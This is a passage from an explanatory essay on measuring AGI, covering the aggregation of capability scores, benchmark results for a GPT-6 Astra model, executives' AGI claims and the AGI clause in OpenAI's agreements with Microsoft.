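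| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage quickly | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could reliably learn something in one session and keep it for the next. Developers work around this by feeding a model long records of earlier work, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive to run, fail on tasks that take weeks of accumulated context, and make a system look more general than it is.

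The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so a grader can use better tests as they appear and reword questions to catch a model whose developer trained it on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may therefore give different scores. They also explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, not merely someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, even though that score is supposed to represent them.

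GPT-5's 57% dates from October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models had no official score. The reasoning score, at least, is probably too low for current systems, since GPT-5.5 solved 85% of ARC-AGI-2, while versions of GPT-5 solved roughly 10% to 18%.

### How should ten scores become one?

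The 57% total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Speech recognition, part of the auditory domain, is worth 4% of the available score, so a dictation program with no other ability would count as 4% of the way to AGI.

A geometric mean, by contrast, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The same changes in GPT-5's profile affect the two means very differently.

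| GPT-5's profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57 | 0 |
| Reasoning raised from 70 to 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Memory storage raised from 0 to 1 | 57 | 39 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 61 | 54 |

Adding 30 points to a system's reasoning score raises the arithmetic mean exactly as much as adding 30 to its memory score. When the memory score is zero, the geometric mean is zero too, so the reasoning gain leaves it unchanged, while the memory gain raises it to 54. If a mind that retains nothing cannot be general, the geometric mean is the more accurate measure of generality.

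The last two rows show its weakness. It is extremely sensitive near zero, so a one-point gain in memory, which could be a grading error, lifts the result from 0 to 39. The result also depends on how the theory divides the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving memories as separate domains, but in the version of CHC theory described by Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, one broad factor covers both. If graders merge the two into a single domain with a score of 20, GPT-5's result rises from 0 to 54 with no change in the model.

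Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single mean by using a whole family of them. For ten domain scores *s*, each member of the family has the form

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even more. If *p* falls without limit, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is high only if a system does well across that range.

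On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's falls from 58% (the figure Fourati uses instead of 57%) to 24%. Fourati also simulates a successor that improves only in memory storage, where it scores 30%. Applied to the profile in the table above, the method would give such a model about 54%.

These figures still depend on arbitrary choices. The formula breaks down on a score of zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. The paper therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31. The range of *p*, from −1 to 1, is also arbitrary, and a stricter range would lower the result for every uneven profile.

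Fourati supports the 24% figure for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles solved and a measure of balance are different quantities, even though both are percentages. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's 85% on ARC-AGI-2 would suggest a very balanced system, but a model with no memory storage would score below 40% on Fourati's measure even with full marks in everything else.

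Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They describe their weights as one of many possible sets and warn that the total "could be misleading". For example, a system could score 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence. People who quote only the 57% leave out the profile, which both papers consider the most informative part of the result.

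### Which abilities matter most?

Reynolds objects to weighting all ten domains equally, because this implies that they matter equally, which is a strong claim. In people, some abilities are more closely tied to general intelligence than others, and some make others possible, so a loss of reasoning would damage mathematics, reading and planning together. A slow system can still learn from its experience, which a system that retains nothing cannot do.

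Reynolds offers illustrative weights that reflect how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in people and how much other abilities depend on that ability. Reasoning gets 14%, memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Applying the full set to the published profile raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. Although the objection began with systems that cannot remember, a model with no memory storage would lose only 7 points under these weights, compared with 10 under equal weights. Any weighted average has this limitation, because a complete failure in one domain can lower the score by no more than that domain's weight.

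Reynolds's other objection is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues test a system once, but a model that scores 70% for reasoning today might score 30% on similar problems tomorrow, without access to the earlier session. Reynolds regards general intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them together under strain, much as shared ancestry and reproduction hold a biological species together. Testers should therefore retest the system after a delay, without outside aids, to check whether its pattern of scores persists, whether it retains what they taught it, and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

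The proposed measure of a profile's shape is the correlation between the first scores and the later ones. Readers also need the actual scores, because a model whose score halved in every domain would still have a perfect correlation. Even so, retesting after a delay addresses the memory problem better than new weights do.

### Do human tests suit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. If every healthy adult has an ability to the same degree, it produces no differences in test scores, and factor analysis cannot detect it. A machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test.

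Abilities may also go together differently in machines than in people. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but cannot remember anything from the day before, a combination that in a person would indicate a neurological disorder. A few good results on human tests are therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. Legg and Hutter made a related point in 2007, noting that some tests of memory and calculation, once considered hallmarks of intelligence, had become trivial for computers.

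Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test of it has to start from them. They also test each ability separately instead of inferring one from another, partly so that a strength in one area cannot mask a weakness in another. This is a good defence of their profile, which uses CHC theory as a checklist and doesn't require machines to share the human pattern of correlations. They cite research that links many abilities of AI systems to the amount of computation used in training, so models may also improve at many abilities together, though not for the reasons people do.

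The defence works less well for a single score. Reynolds bases the weights on correlations found in people and therefore presents them as provisional. Better weights would come from experiments on AI systems that weaken one ability and record what happens to the rest. Equal weights don't depend on human correlations, but nothing about machines supports them either.

Even a sound test of abilities would not show how well a system does a job. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each step from a test score to practical use needs its own evidence. A system that answers legal questions well may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text attached. Sellers of some legal research tools advertised that the tools' design prevented invented answers, but a later evaluation found such errors in more than 17% of queries.

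Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" does not settle these questions, because people are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can certify AGI without ever making a mistake or missing a case. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, which engineers test and use anyway, so the proof is no reason to give up on measurement. The need to specify tasks matters more in practice, because otherwise no one can check a company's claim to have built AGI.

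## Has AGI already been built, and could evidence settle it?

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, both said AGI had arrived or practically arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or named a test. Much of the argument that followed concerned what Astra's results meant rather than whether they were accurate.

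### What the executives claimed

Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This forecast is about what people will be willing to call AGI, so it could come true because models improve or because people get used to a looser meaning of the term.

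His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Earlier systems usually needed a specially written connector for each program, and many programs had none. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use was "almost this universal connector". This is a serious argument for Astra's breadth, since most desk work is done on a computer, but it doesn't show how often Astra gets the work right. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

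Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had trained it on. Fortune (2026) reported that he had deleted an earlier post giving the number as 300,000. The Next Web's article *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he also promised 400,000 more chips, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

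Gary Marcus, the critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, though that doesn't make the claim false. A bigger problem is that he had already made the same claim in March, months before Astra came out, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* R&D World describes his standard at the time as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. If he was still using that standard in September, then by his own account AGI had been achieved before Astra. If he had adopted a stricter one, he didn't say what it was.

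In July, according to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Sam Altman thought AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold. In August the Japanese site Ledge.ai (2026) reported that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that one could call AGI. But a few days after Astra's release, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quoted him as having recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". These statements are compatible, because someone can predict that a label will soon fit while thinking little of it, but they make his year-end forecast almost impossible to check. By late October he had moved on to the label "superintelligence", arguing against a single superintelligence in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

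### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Supporters most often cited Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and one of 62.7%. The model was the same in both tests, but the harness, the software connecting it to the games, handled its memory differently.

Astra reasons privately about the game before each move. The standard harness discards that reasoning between requests, so Astra keeps only the notes it wrote down. The other harness preserves the private reasoning and also summarizes long histories.

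OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept working out the same game from scratch. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

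OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways and saw a similar effect. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. When its reasoning was kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including the one for no extra effort. The loss of earlier reasoning therefore explains the gap much better than limited reasoning effort does.

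The fairer score depends on the comparison. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people, and it also reflects how customers use the model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same bare interface, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work with. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with an older model. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement in one generation.

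With its reasoning kept, Astra was also more efficient than the median person, needing fewer moves on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The human figures came from roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's staff had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover a small part of that. Unlike teaching a class or running a building site, each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and the same move always has the same effect. The test is therefore better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A system that fails at games ordinary people can solve lacks something people have, but one that passes may still be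 unable to learn other things people can.

The role of memory in the two scores points to a deeper disagreement about whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning or can rely on written notes. When Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman about this, he called the mechanism a detail and said that notes on a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as contortions that hide a missing ability. Astra's result supports Brockman's view over the length of a game. It can't show whether notes would still be enough after six months in a job, when an employee would have absorbed thousands of small facts about customers and colleagues, but that could be tested.

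### Office work and reliability

Astra's other results are uneven. The AGI Society collected these, most of them reported by OpenAI.

| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
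| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

Astra was nearly perfect at mathematics that few people can attempt, yet it failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld and more than half of those on AutomationBench. These two tests are the most relevant to Brockman's argument about computer use, and they support a modest version of it. Astra can attempt a very wide range of office tasks, but an employer couldn't rely on it to do all of them unsupervised.

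A percentage doesn't show how people would do on the same tasks. For example, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even though people can solve every game. Applying OpenAI's Charter definition would require human scores on a representative sample of economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of economic work, but the blog techtrenches.dev noted that Astra's launch materials didn't include it. That test was the most relevant to the company's own definition, but its omission isn't evidence of a bad result.

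An average score also conceals how reliability changes with the length of a task. METR's "time horizon" measures this. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model itself can keep running. One can write the curve as

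$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%. METR also found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have far longer horizons, but the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons still matters. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. The same curve then gives the following.

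| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve beyond what METR's data can support, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a headline that a system does ten-hour tasks and a complaint that nobody can trust it with a twenty-minute one could both be accurate. Which figure matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. A programmer who can run a test and try again may accept a 50% success rate, but a pharmacist wouldn't. A long horizon in software is also weak evidence of breadth, because METR chose tasks with clear criteria for success.

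### Mathematics

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence of AI's peak abilities. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations, and it carried a million-dollar prize. Before that, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Axios reported that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

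The Navier–Stokes proof isn't direct evidence that Astra is AGI, however. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal OpenAI model found the proof and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. AGI is supposed to be one system with many abilities, so a company that combines the best results from each of its models is describing a system nobody has built.

Even if a single model had produced all these proofs, it would have shown depth in one field more than breadth. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof line by line, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. Few jobs have such a check. But the proofs do refute the popular objection that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

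### Older tests and the Marcus–Brundage bet

The AGI Society also compared Astra with tests that researchers proposed long before it existed. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, in which it has to originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. In other proposed tests, a machine would study alongside human students, do jobs that people are paid for, or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Researchers have not evaluated Astra directly on several of the abilities that these tests cover, and the coffee test would also require a body.

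Marcus has committed himself to a more definite standard in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The two set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The tasks include mastering almost any new video game within hours, turning published proofs into a form computers can check, and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.

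An anonymous news digest, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the ten tasks. The report is second-hand but seems plausible. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof comes close to the task about proofs. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is at least relevant to the one about video games, although commercial games are far richer than ARC's puzzles.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the business consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI. It says he helped write the definition based on a "well-educated adult" and then switched to ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair about the Pulitzer, which hardly any well-educated adult could win. But the bet predates Astra by more than a year, so he didn't invent its terms to exclude that model. Marcus and Brundage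 also say they drew their list partly from criteria for matching leading humans, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The bet, by contrast, defines what evidence would settle it. Its threshold may be too high or too low, but the two men who made the bet should know in January 2028 who won.

### Four positions on the same systems

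Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, before Astra's scores, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that a language model, like a chess program, learns a single task, but predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of grammar and of much of the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes the other tasks possible.

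People seem to be a counterexample, since patients who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning, and that they can use other software where they are weak. Morris and colleagues would still object that breadth isn't enough. But anyone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's argument should date the "AGI era" to about 2023 and regard Astra as an improvement within it.

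Ben Goertzel has used Astra and disagrees. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The Navier–Stokes proof weakens this objection for AI in general, because nobody had found one before, but less so for Astra, which checked the proof. Goertzel may also mean a kind of creativity other than solving problems posed by others, such as inventing a new field or style of music. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests for that.

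Joscha Bach objects that current models need too much training text. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person yet learn and reason much better. Astra used few moves on ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't address his objection because the count excludes training. The objection matters much less to an employer than to someone who wants to understand intelligence.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that such things will be found, given how uneven the results are. But his standard for AGI is matching all human cognitive abilities, while under many definitions a system needs to match only most of them.

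### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", including art and democracy. Two people can know everything about how a country votes and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, perhaps because one cares most about majority rule and the other about minority rights. Calling a country a democracy also praises it, so both have a reason to fight over the word. Gallie thought such disputes could go on indefinitely without anyone being confused, and more facts wouldn't end them.

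Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of the same features. Calling a machine generally intelligent credits it with an achievement. The idea has many parts, new cases keep changing how people apply it, and rival groups know that others use it differently and exploit this. If so, more evidence about capabilities won't by itself end the argument. In 2023, for example, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

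AGI does not completely fit Gallie's theory. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example that they all try to live up to, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but some researchers deny that it is general.

Some of the disagreement also looks like ordinary vagueness, which people can settle by convention. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Not everyone was persuaded, but textbook writers had a rule to follow. Governments or companies could similarly adopt a rule for AGI for a particular purpose, and evidence could then show whether a system met it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that a high benchmark score establishes strong performance on that benchmark, but can't by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

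Evidence still narrows the dispute by settling factual claims. Before Astra, a sceptic could say that AI needed far more trial and error than people to learn an unfamiliar game, but that is no longer true. Nobody would argue that a pocket calculator is AGI, and a machine that could do every human job better than the person doing it would satisfy nearly every definition. Gallie's kind of dispute arises over systems between those extremes, such as Astra.

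### Should researchers drop the goal?

AGI may be a poor goal if evidence can't settle what it is. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. It also argues that the term lets developers put off hard decisions about what a system is for, because a "general" system is supposedly for everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue more specific goals, accept that there will be many of them, and let more people help choose them.

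The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no single level of ability will suddenly transform the economy or make AI dangerous. The first atomic bomb test left no doubt that something had changed, but an announcement of AGI would not help a business or a government decide what to do, because the effects depend on years of work to fit the technology into hospitals, offices and laws. The release of Astra supports their view so far, since people argued over whether to call it AGI and employers still had to find out which tasks it could handle.

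Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is one of the paper's four authors. They say evolution made humans good at what survival required, and people don't notice the abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do tasks people can't.

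Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A human brain, they say, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are right about that, but it does little to undermine the usual meaning of AGI. People normally call a system general if it can do roughly the range of things people do, and Morris and colleagues' grid requires nothing more. The paper also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best across every possible problem. Most of those problems are patternless, whereas the tasks people care about share a lot of structure, so one system could still be good at very many of them. The replacement goal is also weak because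 somebody has to decide what is "important", much as somebody has to decide what is economically valuable under OpenAI's Charter. Its emphasis on how fast a system learns is more useful, because testers can measure that on any task they choose.

The vagueness may also serve a commercial purpose. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves argues that grand promises about an undefined future technology are almost impossible to check, which helps sustain investment and attention. Such promises can still be sincere. In September 2026 the same vagueness allowed executives to announce that AGI had arrived. It also has a disadvantage for sellers, since rivals can make the same announcement about their own models.

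Astra also shows that safety rules don't have to refer to AGI. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating, because it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because of that rating, the company restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, without first having to decide whether it was AGI. An outside expert could dispute the rating by testing the specific skill.

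There is still a case for keeping the word in other uses. Many useful words, including "adult" and "recession", have vague boundaries, and people set a threshold when a law or a statistic needs one. "AGI" distinguishes a program that plays Go from a system that someone can ask to do almost anything. It also names what several companies say they are trying to build, and outsiders need some way to talk about that ambition as a whole. A list of separate skills would be more exact, but it would leave out the possibility that one system could combine them all.

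The strongest reason to keep the term AGI may be that companies have used it to make promises. OpenAI's Charter, for example, promises to help a rival that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. If OpenAI now treats AGI as a marketing term, it ought to restate that promise using abilities that someone else can test, so that the promise isn't lost when the term is dropped.

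## What happened when AGI was written into a contract?

OpenAI made promises that depend on AGI in its Charter and, from 2019, in its agreements with Microsoft. The terms in the Microsoft agreements, which became known as the AGI clause, determined who could use OpenAI's most advanced technology and, later, who had to pay whom. The two companies rewrote these terms several times, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI.

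### The 2019 agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to add a second billion. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them court filings, reports that in return Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced, however, that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

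The public learned the contract's definition of AGI seven years later, when the document became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and he lost because he filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement copies the Charter's definition almost word for word, changing "highly autonomous systems" to "a highly autonomous system".

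The contract therefore had all the Charter's ambiguities. In its announcement of the same deal, OpenAI described AGI differently, as a system that could reach world-expert level in a field and master "more fields than any one human". A system that did routine office jobs better and more cheaply than human staff might satisfy the contract but fall far short of that description.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI. In November 2023 VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* quoted the company's explanation that AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could keep using earlier models but would have no right to the ones that counted as AGI. According to Siegler, the board was supposed to consult Microsoft before deciding.

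OpenAI presented this as a protection for the public. It said Microsoft had accepted a request to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". If the technology became as powerful as its makers expected, no investor would own the rights to it.

The contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since it would then keep its best technology for itself, while Microsoft gained if the declaration came late or never. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to wait, because it needed money and computers from Microsoft, its main backer. In 2021 Altman emailed Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and in late 2023 he was still hoping for further investment to cover the cost of training models.

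Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide what counts as AGI, but he foresaw a possible "big dispute". He said Microsoft could object to OpenAI's decisions as a minority shareholder, whereas the Hershey Trust, another nonprofit that owns a business, has no such shareholder.

Microsoft also had an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure. Those changes needed investors' approval, weighted by how much each had contributed, and GeekWire found that Microsoft's share was 85%.

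### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and that year's agreement reportedly contained a more concrete test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, described the test in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

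The $100 billion figure was roughly the total profit that OpenAI's early investors could receive under its caps, and had nothing to do with research on intelligence. The test therefore measured whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its backers in full. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had found the cap larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". By tying AGI to such a high cap, the 2023 agreement pushed the likely date of AGI, as the contract defined it, far into the future.

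The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away. That suited Microsoft, which would keep its licence until then. In a year when it received its largest investment so far, OpenAI gave up much of its freedom to declare AGI early. The reported wording does not specify who would judge whether a system had the required "ability". Accounts also conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed until 2030, AGI or not, while GeekWire writes that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

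A profit threshold is a poor guide to capability, because profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. Suppose OpenAI had a system that could do most desk work and brought in $500 billion a year in sales. With no serious rival, OpenAI might keep 20% of that as profit and reach $100 billion in one year. If three other companies had equally good systems, competition might cut the margin to 1%, and reaching $100 billion would take twenty years. Until then, customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices, and the system would not count as AGI under the contract.

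An AI could also earn $100 billion without being general. A system that could only choose which advertisements to show people might earn $10 billion a year and reach that total in ten years.

The reported wording deals with some of these cases. "Only when" makes profit necessary but not sufficient, so if the 2019 definition also applied, the advertising system would not count as AGI because it is too narrow. A capable system that earned little would not count either, because of its low profit. Under the combined test, AGI could therefore be declared too late but hardly ever too early, and both effects favoured Microsoft.

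The word "ability" makes the test less strict, since a system that could earn $100 billion would qualify even if OpenAI gave it away. But someone would have to estimate the prices, costs and competitors of a business that did not exist. That weakens the main attraction of a profit test, which is that accountants can check it, because they can check actual earnings much more easily.

### Two companies that could block each other

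At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure with a more conventional one. It needed Microsoft's consent soon, because a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval to get the AGI clause removed. According to Futurism's account of a Wall Street Journal report, sources said Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Both may have been sincere, but each man's opinion matched his company's interest, so neither was well placed to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

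Declaring AGI in 2025 would have been risky for OpenAI. The company was still losing money, so Microsoft could have disputed whether OpenAI's systems had the "ability" to earn $100 billion, perhaps in court and for years. Such a dispute would also have delayed the restructuring. OpenAI could use the possibility of a declaration as leverage without making one, just as Microsoft could use its veto.

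### The expert panel

The companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft approved the restructuring and ended up with about 27% of the new for-profit company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

OpenAI (2025) also announced a new procedure for declaring AGI, although much less now depended on the declaration. OpenAI would still make it, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify it.

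| What Microsoft had | What AGI would change |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Nothing before the end of 2032, and the licence now covered models built after AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Access would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | The arrangement would end when the panel verified AGI |
| Exclusive rights, including sales of access to OpenAI's models through Azure | Exclusivity would end |

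OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and the revenue share allows a rough estimate of how much. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. If the share applied to all of that revenue, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $4 billion for the year, and it would owe more as it grew. The agreement spread the payments over a longer period, so OpenAI could have paid less in any one year.

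Microsoft stood to gain from any delay in verifying AGI, and most of all if the panel never verified it, because the announcement gave no other end date for the revenue share. It had one modest reason to want AGI declared. The new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but limited the computing power behind its models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI described those limits as far above what leading models then required.

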